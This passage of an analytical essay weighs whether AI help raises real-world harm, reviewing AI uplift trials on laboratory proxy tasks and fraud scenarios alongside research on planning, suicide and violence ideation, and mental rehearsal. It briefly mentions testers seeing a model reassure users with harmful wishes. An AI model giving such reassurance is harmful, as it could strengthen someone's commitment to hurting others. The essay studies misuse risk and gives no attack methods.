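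The participants worked on five proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. They knew what result they had to achieve, but nobody taught them how, so they had to work out the method and materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
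| Succeeded at the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Median attempts needed to succeed at cell culture | 4 | 3 |
| Left early or missed too many sessions | 15.8% (12 of 76) | 16.9% (13 of 77) |

AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Given how few did, the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

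The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

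The gain was much smaller in the laboratory (1.4 times) than at the computer (4.16 times), though participants in both trials used AI models from roughly the same period. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to recognise wrong answers and didn't know what to ask next. Some of the skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

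The laboratory result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. These trials are also hard to calibrate. In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic compared people with and without Claude on basic laboratory procedures and found no benefit, but there were only eight participants and all of them did surprisingly well.

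### Why the AI group got further

The most interesting finding about follow-through concerns people who didn't finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, counting starting a task as its first step. People with AI started tasks more often than the others, and a larger share of them reached each later step, except the last step of one task.

The 21 out of 22 result is less lopsided than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. They are cumulative, so a group that pulls ahead early in a task is likely to stay ahead at the later steps. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin one of the other tasks, so a lead in cell culture could carry over to that task. AI probably did help people progress. The researchers' statistical model, which considers how far each person got, puts the probability at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

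Perhaps the AI group got further because they knew more. The researchers say that participants first had to find out how to approach a task and which materials they needed, and that this alone could keep them from doing any meaningful work. An AI model can answer such questions quickly. People with AI also needed fewer attempts to succeed at cell culture, which seems to reflect skill more than persistence.

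There is little sign that AI made people more persistent, since the drop-out rates in the two groups were nearly identical. Two of the 13 people who dropped out of the AI group left within 48 hours, before they had used the AI. Without them, the rate would be 11 out of 75, or 14.7%, still close to the 15.8% in the other group. The two groups also reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

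One result fits neither explanation very well. In one of the core tasks, participants had to request materials before starting the practical work. Those with AI made their first request sooner than the others, but took about as long to request the correct materials, because the models often gave them wrong answers. Having a definite next step may be enough to get people moving, even if the step is wrong, which would be a small piece of evidence for behavioural uplift. But the AI users presumably also believed the answers they were given, and thinking you know what to do can have the same effect as knowing. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the models supplied facts and plans together.

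Knowledge probably explains most of the AI group's lead, but the equal drop-out rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers paid participants by the hour and added a bonus at the end, so even people who had lost all interest in the tasks had a reason to keep coming in.

### A usable document and an act

A study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separates facts from practical help more explicitly. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. They sent each model a series of 12 prompts covering the stages of a fraud, from planning to expansion, and ran 20,088 evaluations.

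An AI grader scored every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. Information access measures how much the response improves on an ordinary web search, and actionability measures whether it contains something a fraudster could use. A refusal gets 1 on both. For actionability, a 2 means generic information, a 3 means a customised draft that still needs work, and a 4 means material that is ready to use.

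Most responses were of little use to a criminal. For actionability, 88.5% scored 2 or below, compared with 67.5% for information access. Models often gathered information without turning it into something practical. Only 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more for actionability, and 7.5% for information access.

The two scores had a correlation of 0.785, so each accounts for about 62% of the variance in the other. Part of this correlation probably arises because every refusal gets the lowest score on both scales. Among responses in which the model helped, the scores for facts and practical materials may differ more often than the correlation suggests.

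Scoring them separately is an improvement on asking only whether a model gave out forbidden information. But actionability is a property of a text, and no would-be fraudsters took part in the study. Even with messages ready to send, someone running a romance scam has to send them, keep up a false identity while gaining the victim's trust, ask for money, and be willing to take it. Many people who would enjoy reading a finished script might never do any of this.

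The scale could also miss the kind of help that worked in the planning experiments. The employees who wrote down a time for their flu shot got no new materials. A chatbot that helped someone choose a day and time to begin a fraud might score low for actionability, since it would have given them nothing to use on a victim. Yet it might do more to get them started than a well-written email would.

### What assigned and paid goals hide

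None of these trials let participants decide whether to pursue the goal. Anthropic told its participants what to plan. Zhang and colleagues assigned their first group whichever set of problems had the fewest completed answers, and most of those participants were staff paid by the hour regardless of how well they did. Hong and colleagues let people choose which tasks to work on and when, which left some room for initiative, but everyone had already agreed to spend eight weeks in the laboratory.

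The trials fixed the attempt rate at close to 100% in both groups, so they don't measure whether anyone would have started without being asked or how long they would have kept going without pay. Anthropic acknowledges this and lists "actor persistence" among the real-world factors that its text-based trials don't capture.

The rules of the trials also limited how persistent people could be. Anthropic's biologists had to stop after 16 hours. Hong and colleagues banned participants from studying the tasks outside their sessions, so nobody could stay up all night reading, as someone obsessed with a plot might. The participants also knew that the exercise was safe and legal, so they had no reason to feel guilty or worry about the police.

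This could bias the results in either direction. Epoch AI suggests that trials may underestimate uplift, because real attackers could have much more time, motivation and grit than volunteers. Trials may overestimate it if the task is too simple, or if the researchers provide a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get. Paying participants could also hide a benefit of AI. If people without AI would normally give up in the second week while people with AI would keep going, paying both groups to stay would remove that difference.

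### When success is the term that matters

Defenders of capability trials can reply that for rare and very difficult attacks, the chance of success matters far more than the number of people who try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to carry out such an attack, 2% of them try each year, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That makes 200 attempts a year and, on average, one successful attack every 50 years.

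If planning help had the large effect (d = 0.65) that Gollwitzer and Sheeran found for ordinary goals, the share who try would rise from 2% to about 6.2%, and there would be a successful attack every 16 years. If AI instead raised the chance of success to one in 100, the original 200 attempts would produce two successful attacks every year. Even if all 10,000 people tried, they would succeed only about once a year without better skills.

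An attempt rate of 2% can rise by a factor of 50 at most, while a success rate of one in 10,000 can rise by a factor of up to 10,000. When the potential damage is enormous, even a small chance of such an increase is worth testing for. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it describes AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely but potentially very destructive.

I think this argument is a good reason to run capability trials, but it depends on AI being able to provide very large gains. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.4 times per task. Small gains could compound over the many steps of an attack. If five steps were independent and AI raised the chance of success at each by that factor, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. But the researchers estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for completing all three core tasks, so they found no sign of compounding.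 Tripling the attempt rate would matter more than gains of that size. Future trials with newer models may well find larger gains.

Difficult attacks also take a long time, which gives people many chances to quit. If Klempner is even roughly right about how quickly plotters drop out, persistence matters for these attacks too, and a trial that pays all its participants to stay can't measure it.

Technical help makes less difference for easier crimes. If 80% of the people who set out to assault someone already succeed, perfect help could raise the number of assaults by only a quarter. Almost every adult knows how to injure another person and is physically able to do it, so a lack of knowledge or skill can't be the reason very few ever try.

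## The case that motive, restraint and opportunity decide

A third view is that people do harm when they want to badly enough, when conscience, fear and the law don't hold them back, and when they get the chance. If almost anyone could injure someone and hardly anyone tries, something besides skill must be stopping people. People who meet all three conditions will usually work out a plan without help, and having a plan won't make anyone else act.

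On this view, planning is mainly a sign of how strong an intention already is. People who have made up their minds tend to work out the details, so planners would act more often than other people even if planning had no effect. A detailed plan written by an AI would not give a half-hearted person the determination that people who make their own plans usually have.

People who hold this view can also doubt that results on flu shots and exercise carry over to violence. Someone who wants to attack an ex-partner usually also wants to stay out of prison, and may believe the attack would be wrong. If-then plans do more for highly motivated people, so they might do little for someone with mixed feelings.

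### How often violent thoughts lead to violence

Violent thoughts are common. The criminologist Manuel Eisner and his colleagues questioned 1,465 young people in Zurich at the ages of 15, 17 and 20, according to the University of Cambridge. At 17, about 25% of the boys and 13% of the girls had spent time in the past 30 days imagining killing someone they knew. By 20, the figures had fallen to 14% and 5.5%. Iowa State University cites a 1993 survey of university students in which as many as 79% of men and 66% of women reported homicidal thoughts or fantasies.

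Murder is so rare that almost none of these thoughts can lead to it. But a fantasy isn't an intention, so these surveys don't help much in estimating the attempt rate. Eisner's team also didn't examine whether the thoughts led to violence.

For *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 5,726 students in China aged 12 to 18 whether they had thought about murder in the past six months, planned it, prepared for it or attempted it.

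| | All students | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | 9.9% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Plans | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Preparation | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Attempts | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If everyone who reported a later step had also taken the earlier ones, about 28% of the students with murderous thoughts made a plan and 6% made an attempt. Boys had about 1.7 times the odds of girls of having murderous thoughts, but about seven times the odds of making an attempt. Students who physically bullied others had 2.4 times the odds of having the thoughts and 12.8 times the odds of making an attempt. People who act on murderous thoughts may therefore differ from people who only have them in something like their willingness to hurt others, which a plan can't provide.

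These figures are shaky, though, because only about 34 students reported an attempt and nobody checked what they had done. A handful of teenagers who ticked "yes" to everything as a joke could have inflated both the number of attempts and the link with bullying.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study political violence, similarly treat radical opinion and radical action as separate, because most people with extreme opinions never do anything violent. Some people join violent groups for friendship, status or excitement, and only later adopt the group's opinions.

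Threat assessors, who advise police forces and schools on whether someone is likely to attack, often describe a path from a grievance to thoughts of violence, then to planning, preparation and an attack. They generally worry more about someone who has started preparing than someone who is only angry. This makes sense whether planning is a sign of determination or a cause of violence. But researchers worked out this path largely by looking back at the lives of people who had attacked, so they can say that many attackers planned, but not how many other people made similar plans and gave up.

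### Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts

Researchers have much better data on suicide than on violence against others, because they can survey large numbers of people about their suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. The rates don't carry over directly to violence, because suicidal people are often ill or in great distress, and fear of prison plays little part in what they do. Still, suicide is the best-measured case of an act that many people think about and most have strong reasons to avoid.

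For the World Mental Health surveys, a project of the World Health Organization, interviewers spoke to 84,850 adults in 17 countries. At some point in their lives, 9.2% had had suicidal thoughts, 3.1% had made a plan and 2.7% had made an attempt. Among people who had had suicidal thoughts, the rates were:

| | Share of people with suicidal thoughts | Share who made an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Had made a plan | 33.6% | 56.0% |
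| Had not made a plan | 66.4% | 15.4% |
| Everyone with suicidal thoughts | 100% | 29.0% |

Multiplying across the rows shows that 18.8% of people with suicidal thoughts had a plan and made an attempt, while 10.2% made an attempt without a plan. So about 35% of those who attempted suicide had never made a plan. Planning isn't necessary for an attempt, and it often doesn't lead to one, since 44% of the people with a plan never made an attempt. Among 3,702 first-year university students in New Zealand, the share of those with a plan who had never attempted suicide was higher, at 70.2%, according to *Prevalence and associations of lifetime, 12-month, and 30-day suicidal thoughts and behaviours*.

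In a single year, far fewer people go from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. *Suicidal transition rates and their predictors in the adult general population* reports that 4.2% of French adults had suicidal thoughts in 2021 and 0.5% attempted suicide, or about one in eight of those with suicidal thoughts. *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* puts the yearly attempt rate among people with suicidal thoughts at 15.1% in high-income countries and 20.2% in poorer ones. But the French paper also cites a review of 18 studies that followed people over time and found attempt rates between 2.6% and 37% among those with suicidal thoughts. That range is too wide to settle on a single attempt rate, especially since these studies also count people who never decided to act.

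The causes of suicidal thoughts seem to differ from the causes of acting on them. In the World Mental Health surveys, people with a mental disorder had roughly three to six times the odds of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts. Among people who already had suicidal thoughts, those with a disorder had at most twice the odds of going further. The disorders most strongly linked to an attempt in this group involved drugs, alcohol or poor impulse control, which fits the idea that restraint matters. In *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Lifetime Suicide Attempts*, a study of 5,877 Americans, Kessler, Borges and Walters similarly found that every significant risk factor was more closely related to having suicidal thoughts than to progressing from thoughts to a plan or attempt.

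*Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults*, a German study, found no association between attempting suicide and how long or how often people had had suicidal thoughts. This counts against the view that motive decides whether people act, if people who want something more also think about it more. However, only 33 of the 130 people with suicidal thoughts had made an attempt, so the study could easily have missed an association. How often people think about an act may also be a poor measure of how much they want to do it.

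### Why planners act more often

In the World Mental Health surveys, people with a suicide plan had 7.5 times the odds of an attempt compared with people who had suicidal thoughts but no plan. That is equivalent to an effect size (d) of about 1.11. The average effect was 0.65 in Gollwitzer and Sheeran's review, and effects were 0.2 or less in the big field trials.

If planning affected suicide attempts as much as it affected ordinary goals in that review, it could raise the attempt rate from 15.4%, the rate among people without a plan, to about 37%. With a d of 0.2, it could raise the rate to only about 21%. The actual rate among planners was 56%, so other differences between planners and non-planners probably explain between half and nearly all of the gap.

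The most obvious difference is the strength of their intentions. Statisticians call this a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them appear together. To see how much difference a confounder can make, suppose that 1,000 people hold some intention and that planning has no effect on whether they act on it.

| | People | Share who plan | Share who act, with or without a plan |
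|---|---|---|---|
| Strong intention | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| Weak intention | 800 | 10% | 5% |

The planners are 120 people with strong intentions and 80 with weak ones. Of these 200, 64 act (32%). Only 80 of the other 800 people have strong intentions, and 76 of the 800 act (9.5%). Planners act more than three times as often as the others, although nobody acts because of a plan.

Researchers can most reliably remove this problem by choosing at random who gets help with planning, as in the flu-shot trial. Both groups then have about the same mix of strong and weak intentions. Where that isn't possible, researchers can measure people's intentions before anyone plans, and compare planners with non-planners whose intentions were equally strong. This works less well because a questionnaire measures intentions only roughly, so some difference in intentions will remain between the groups. Planning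 may also strengthen a person's commitment, so adjusting for intentions measured afterwards would remove part of the effect researchers are looking for.

Surveys about people's whole lives can't meet these conditions. They ask about thoughts, plans and attempts all at once, sometimes decades later, and someone who made an attempt may be more likely to remember having planned it. Records of chatbot conversations would also be confounded, since a person who asks for a detailed plan is probably more determined than one who asks a vague question.

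### What happens when obstacles are added

When governments have restricted access to a common and very lethal method of suicide, deaths from that method have usually fallen. In several well-documented cases the total number of suicides has fallen as well, so many people evidently didn't switch to another method. These cases count against the assumption that anyone who is determined to die will find a way. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

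A restriction of this kind doesn't make people less unhappy, so motive can't be the only thing that decides who dies. That rules out the simplest version of the view, in which a determined person always eventually succeeds, but not a version in which opportunity also matters.

Figures on deaths alone can't show how much of the fall in deaths comes from a change in follow-through. An obstacle may delay some people until the crisis has passed, so that they never make an attempt. Others may still make an attempt, but in a way they are more likely to survive.

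If delays protect people, an AI that shortens the time between a harmful thought and being ready to act could be dangerous. This is probably the best argument that planning help matters even for people with strong motives. But the restrictions that saved lives were physical. Planning help mostly removes mental work, such as deciding when to act, and nobody knows whether having to do that work protects people in the same way.

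Many people who attempt suicide don't seem to be held up by the need to plan. Kessler and colleagues found that about 90% of unplanned first attempts, and 60% of planned ones, came within a year of the person's first suicidal thoughts. Help with planning could hardly have sped up the unplanned attempts. It might make more difference to people whose suicidal thoughts last longer, since they seem more likely to plan.

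### Plans for staying safe

Several researchers have assigned people to plan how to avoid self-harm, though it would be unethical to assign anyone to plan self-harm itself. They use a volitional help sheet, which lists situations that may tempt people to harm themselves, along with safer ways to respond. Participants match situations with responses to make if-then plans. For example, someone might decide that if they feel trapped, they will do something else instead of harming themselves.

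The first trial, *An exploratory randomised trial of a simple, brief psychological intervention* (Armitage, Abdul Rahim and colleagues, 2016), looked promising. It included 226 patients who had been admitted to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur after harming themselves. One group used the help sheet, and a second made if-then plans without it. A third saw the same lists as the first, and so had the same information, but didn't link situations to responses.

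Three months later, the help-sheet group reported less suicidal thinking and behaviour than the group that only saw the lists, and rated a future attempt as less likely. But the researchers reached only 47% of the patients for the follow-up. For everyone else, they reused the answers from the start of the trial.

A larger trial in Edinburgh avoided this problem by using hospital records, which were complete for 99% of the patients. O'Connor, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *A brief psychological intervention to reduce repetition of self-harm*, gave the help sheet to half of 518 people admitted after a suicide attempt. Within six months, 26% of those given the sheet had returned to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 28% of those who received only usual care. Chance could easily produce this difference, which is equivalent to a d of about -0.06. The plausible range is about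 -0.30 to 0.18, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the effect of planning on flu shots.

Two trials outside hospitals had similar results:

- Paterson, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self‐harm in the community*, recruited 469 adults who had recently harmed themselves. Half made if-then plans, while the rest picked out the situations that tempted them most and were asked to try to avoid self-harm. There was no overall difference after three months, though more than half of the participants had dropped out.
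- Keyworth, Leather and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm*, recruited 1,040 British adults who had harmed themselves at some point. The comparison group used a help sheet about exercise. After six months, the groups didn't differ significantly in self-harm, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts, even though 88% of those given the self-harm sheet had made plans.

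A general inability to benefit from planning doesn't explain these results. Toli, Webb and Hardy (2015), in *Does forming implementation intentions help people with mental health problems*, pooled 28 experiments on goals that included relaxing, exercising and attending therapy appointments, and found an average effect size (d) of 0.99. The experiments averaged fewer than 60 participants each, so publication bias may have inflated that figure. Still, planning probably helps many people with mental health problems to do ordinary things. It seems to do much less for an act driven by intense distress.

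That supports the view that a plan influences behaviour less than motive does, although the help sheet may not be a fair test of planning. Its plans usually rely on the person noticing a feeling, such as being trapped or defeated, which may be harder to recognise than the opening of a flu clinic. They also have to overcome a strong urge. A plan to do harm would support the person's urge, so it might not need to be as strong to make a difference.

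Paterson and colleagues did find that people who strongly intended to avoid self-harm harmed themselves less often in the situations they had planned for (d of about 0.20). People who often had mental images of self-harm benefited similarly. If strong intentions also make plans for harmful goals more effective, planning help would matter most to the people who already most want to do harm. Planning would then be both a sign of a strong intention and a cause of acting on it.

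According to the theory of suicidal behaviour behind the Edinburgh trial, if-then plans might make people either more or less likely to act on thoughts of self-harm. Among patients who filled in the sheet and had been in hospital for self-harm in the previous ten years, the share who returned was 8.6 percentage points lower than in the comparison group. Among those with no such history, it was 8.3 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the contrast between them was. O'Connor and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance and say that other researchers need to repeat it.

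### From revenge ideas to revenge

The help-sheet trials concern people who harm themselves. Research on malevolent creativity, the invention of new ways to harm others, comes closer to the intentions that worry evaluators. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* describes two studies in which people thought up ways to take revenge in imaginary situations, such as a neighbour refusing to pay them for work. When asked, only 18.7% of the 107 participants in one study and 7.1% of the 79 in the other said they would carry out their ideas in real life.

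In both studies, the people who said no came up with better revenge ideas than those who said yes. In other research, police officers working in a maximum-security prison were better at inventing harmful schemes than the inmates. If people who are good at devising harm are often unwilling to do it, something other than a lack of ideas is holding them back.

Motive seems to matter more. When the researchers asked another 160 people what would make them act on their revenge ideas, the highest-rated reason was that the wrongdoer had hurt their friends or family (4.11 on a scale from 1 to 5), followed by the wrongdoer showing no remorse (3.71). But these are predictions about imaginary situations, and people are often wrong about what they would do.

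The low share who said yes also isn't strong evidence of moral restraint. According to other work cited in the same paper, between 70% and 90% of creative ideas of all kinds are never carried out. Harmful ideas might mostly fail for the same reasons as harmless ones, such as lack of time, and planning can help with those problems.

Researchers can't test this directly, because they would have to find people who intended to hurt someone, help half of them plan, and compare how many in each half went on to do harm. They also can't give volunteers a harmful goal. The paper suggests competitive games and virtual reality as substitutes. But deceiving or attacking an opponent in a game is usually within the rules, and players don't risk arrest. Such an experiment could show whether a plan helps people carry out an attack they feel free to make, but it would show much less about people held back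 by guilt or the fear of prison.

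## Whether mental rehearsal leads to an act or replaces it

Mental rehearsal means imagining an act or its outcome in advance, alone or in conversation. A person who keeps imagining revenge might be practising for it, or might find the fantasy satisfying enough that they never take revenge. Experiments on ordinary goals suggest that the effect of rehearsal depends on what people imagine.

A runner preparing for a marathon could picture the steps, such as packing her kit the night before and jogging to work, or the result, such as crossing the finish line while her friends cheer. She could also rehearse an if-then plan, which ties a run to a particular moment. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found that if-then plans work better when people rehearse them, but it is less clear whether picturing steps or results makes anyone act.

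### Picturing the steps or the result

The best-known experiment is by Pham and Taylor (1999), who worked with first-year university students in the five to seven days before a midterm exam. Some students imagined good study habits (the process of doing well), others imagined getting a good grade, and others imagined both. A comparison group only monitored themselves. Imagining the process led students to study more and get better grades, apparently because they planned better and felt less anxious. Taylor and colleagues (1998) had also reported that imagining the process, but not success, helped people make progress with several goals and stressful events.

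The effect on grades is less certain than its fame suggests. Cole, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, point out that the students who imagined studying did not get significantly better grades than the comparison group. Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski (2025), in *On the Dangers of Overthinking*, report that they did get better grades than the students who imagined a good grade. So part of that gap may have come from imagining a good grade, which could have held students back.

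*Mental Simulation Effects on Performance*, a later test with college students from the Middle East, found that the type of imagining made no difference to midterm results. But students who imagined the process became more confident in their predictions of how they would do. That kind of confidence could make people more likely to attempt a harmful act, even if they were no more able to carry it out.

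Cole and colleagues pooled 94 randomised studies with 5,685 participants and found an average effect of 0.49, on a scale almost identical to d. The average hides a lot of variation:

| What people imagined | Comparisons | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps towards a goal | 5 | 0.17 | -0.09 to 0.43 |
| A good result | 15 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| A good result and an obstacle to it | 8 | 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.81 |
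| A bad result | 3 | 0.16 | -0.51 to 0.83 |
| Performing a task | 52 | 0.48 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| Performing a task very well | 34 | 0.67 | 0.34 to 1.00 |

Most of the ranges overlap, and the types of imagining did not differ significantly in an overall test. Only five comparisons involved picturing steps, which is too few to conclude that picturing a result works better.

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people mentally rehearsed a task, such as a golf putt or a sequence of piano notes, and then did it because the researchers told them to. These studies show that rehearsal improves performance. Like the capability trials, they can't show whether it makes people more likely to act, because everyone in both groups makes the attempt. Repeatedly rehearsing an act could therefore raise the chance of success without changing the attempt rate.

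The studies of health habits, such as eating more fruit and vegetables, come closer to measuring follow-through. Their average effect was 0.37, about the same as the change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found when experimenters strengthened people's intentions. But the studies in the review were small, with at most 181 people in any group that did the imagining, and more than half of the comparisons measured behaviour on the same day as the imagining. Cole and colleagues saw no sign of publication bias, though the evidence on planning also looked stronger before the large field trials.

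Adding imagery to a plan doesn't reliably help either. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports two randomised trials that did this, one with imagined steps and the other with imagined results. Neither got people to exercise more. The researchers suspect that imagining an idealised result may distract people from the cue they are supposed to notice.

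### Fantasies that use up the energy to act

If imagining success feels a little like succeeding, it might leave people with less drive to do the work. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) tested this idea in four experiments with American students.

In one experiment, 164 women imagined themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half continued the glamorous fantasy, and the other half began to question it. The researchers measured systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort. It fell by 1.7 points in the glamorous group and rose by 0.2 in the other, a small difference. In another experiment, 50 students expected to compete for a $200 essay prize. Those who imagined winning and enjoying the money rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined things going badly.

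Only the third experiment followed people after they left the laboratory. Students imagined either a perfect week ahead or whatever came to mind about the week. Those who imagined a perfect week felt less energetic immediately, and a week later they reported accomplishing less (d ≈ 0.64). Only 40 students finished, and the result barely reached statistical significance. The questionnaire also asked how disappointed they were and how the week compared with what they had imagined. Students who had pictured a perfect week were almost bound to give worse answers to those two questions, however much they had accomplished.

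In the last experiment, 80 students ate salty crackers, and half of them then drank as much water as they wanted. Each student imagined either getting an A or drinking a glass of ice water. Among students who were no longer thirsty, blood pressure fell by 7.1 points when they imagined the A and 1.6 when they imagined the water. Among thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 points when they imagined the water and not at all when they imagined the A. A fantasy seems to relax people most when it is about something they badly want at that moment. If that is true of revenge, fantasizing about it would calm the people with the strongest grievances most.

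There are two problems with taking comfort from this. First, Cole and colleagues found that imagining good results had a small positive effect across 15 comparisons, most of which measured behaviour more directly than blood pressure does. Second, lost energy matters only for acts that take energy, and sending a threatening message takes about as little as returning a postcard. Kappes and Oettingen note that in earlier experiments, imagining an outcome made people more likely to do easy things, such as returning a prepaid postcard or accepting a free trial of cable television.

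In a technique called mental contrasting, people imagine the result they want and then the obstacles to it. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) found that this strengthens commitment in people who expect to succeed and weakens it in people who don't. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) reported that it also energizes people who expect to succeed. In theory, the technique therefore helps people choose which goals to pursue.

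Clayton McClure and colleagues studied 61 Polish students who wrote about an upcoming exam. Students' expectations predicted their grades no better when their writing moved from the result to the obstacles. Students who wrote this way got especially low grades if their minds often wandered to the exam, perhaps because they dwelt on what could go wrong. But the researchers hadn't assigned them to think that way, and those who worried may have had good reason to expect low grades.

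### Violent fantasies

The main theory of how violent fantasies could lead to violence comes from the psychologist L. Rowell Huesmann. In his theory, people learn scripts mostly by watching others. A script covers how a situation unfolds, including how to respond and what happens next. Each rehearsal makes a script easier to recall. When something in real life resembles the start of a script, the script comes to mind and can guide what the person does.

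A script resembles an if-then plan, in that a cue brings up a prepared response. But script theory adds a step. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, people check a script against their goals and moral beliefs before they act on it. That check could explain why so few of the people who rehearse violence commit it. Gilbert and Daffern (2017), in *Aggressive scripts, violent fantasy and violent behavior*, note that aggressive rehearsal is common among people who have never offended.

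Violent people seem to rehearse violence more. *Aggressive Script Rehearsal in Adult Offenders* compared the scripts of 94 men in Australian prisons. Those with a history of more frequent and severe aggression rehearsed more often, imagined worse violence and felt more excitement. They also said their scripts had become more severe over time. Fantasy could have gradually escalated into violence, but the results fit equally well if these men had always been more violent than the others and had fantasies to match. A single survey of prisoners can't distinguish between these explanations. Neither can the community survey in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, in which people who approved of violence both rehearsed it and behaved aggressively more often.

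Following the same people over time is a better test. Murray, Obsuth and colleagues (2016), in *Shaping aggressive personality in adolescence*, used data on the Zurich teenagers at 15 and 17 to test whether aggressive thoughts predicted later aggressive behaviour, after accounting for how aggressive the teenagers already were, and whether behaviour predicted later thoughts in the same way. Aggressive behaviour at 15 predicted more aggressive thoughts at 17, but the thoughts didn't predict later aggression. The researchers conclude that aggressive thoughts look more like a reaction to aggression, or a product of the same causes, than a cause of it.

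This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that violent fantasies lead to violence, because the design controls for much of the prior inclination that confounds the prison studies. It isn't an experiment, though, and something that changed between ages 15 and 17 could have affected both thoughts and behaviour. The two-year gap is a bigger problem, because if an evening of rehearsal made someone more dangerous for the next few days, a questionnaire two years later would probably miss it. Laboratory experiments cover the short term. In them, people who dwell on someone who has just insulted them tend to stay angrier and retaliate more than people who are distracted. Researchers assign people to these conditions at random, so prior inclination can't explain the difference, but the retaliation is mild and legal, such as a blast of loud noise.

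Fantasy could also replace an act by relieving the feelings behind it. *When severe violence becomes a script* credits Gilbert and Daffern with showing that rehearsal without action reduces negative feelings, which makes people want to rehearse again. Someone who feels better after imagining an attack may be less likely to feel the need to carry it out that night, but also more likely to return to the fantasy, and according to Huesmann's theory, each return makes the script easier to recall. This evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

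### Images of suicide

Many suicidal people have vivid mental images of attempting suicide, or of what would happen afterwards. According to the theory behind the Edinburgh help-sheet trial, such images are among the things that may move a person from thoughts to an attempt, partly because they can act as practice.

Interviewing people about their past images raises the same difficulty as with the prisoners. The most distressed people may have the most vivid images and also be the most likely to attempt suicide, even if the images have no effect. An experiment that assigned people to imagine suicide would be unethical. In Paterson and colleagues' trial, plans for staying safe seemed to help people who often had images of self-harm, so a different plan can evidently still help someone who has them.

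### What this predicts for conversations with a chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot can include any of these kinds of rehearsal, often several within a few minutes. If results from ordinary goals also hold for harmful ones, the predictions would be roughly as follows.

| What the conversation does | Predicted effect on the chance of acting |
|---|---|
| Goes over an if-then plan | Raises it |
| Walks through the steps | Leaves it unchanged or raises it slightly |
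| Dwells on how good the result would feel | May lower it for acts that take sustained effort, and raise it for easy ones |
| Sets the result against practical obstacles | Raises it if the person expects to succeed, lowers it if not |
| Dwells only on failure | Probably leaves it unchanged, on very little evidence |

The prediction about obstacles is the most awkward one for AI developers. Pointing out practical difficulties to someone with a harmful wish seems cautious, and it may well discourage a person who already doubts that they could do it, but it might leave a confident person more committed. Reassurance of the kind that Anthropic's testers saw from Claude Mythos 5.1 could make this worse, because high expectations of success seem to turn thinking about obstacles into commitment.

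In the experiments on mental contrasting, people thought about obstacles to something they wanted, not about whether they should want it, so the results don't address moral doubts. Script theory includes a moral check between recalling a script and acting on it. A chatbot that asks how the victim's family would feel engages that check, while one that agrees the victim deserves it would weaken the check. This follows from the theory, but none of the experiments on imagining ordinary goals tested it.

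It is also unclear how much repetition matters. Huesmann's theory implies that someone who rehearses an attack with a chatbot every night for months should be at much greater risk than someone who does it once. Yet Cole and colleagues found no link between the amount of rehearsal and the size of its effect. Their finding doesn't settle the question, because half the studies they reviewed involved about three minutes of imagining or less, and the longest courses of rehearsal were mostly practice for physical skills. Their search also ended in May 2020, so the participants imagined what a researcher had told them to, without anything like a modern chatbot to add new details or continue from the previous night's conversation.

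## Whether a plan still works when an AI writes it

In most experiments where planning helped, people made the plan themselves, even if they only wrote down a date and time. A chatbot can make the plan for them. This might make planning help more effective, since many people never get round to making a plan, or less effective, since people may care less about a plan they didn't make. Psychologists use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that a goal or plan is one's own.

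### Goals written by an AI

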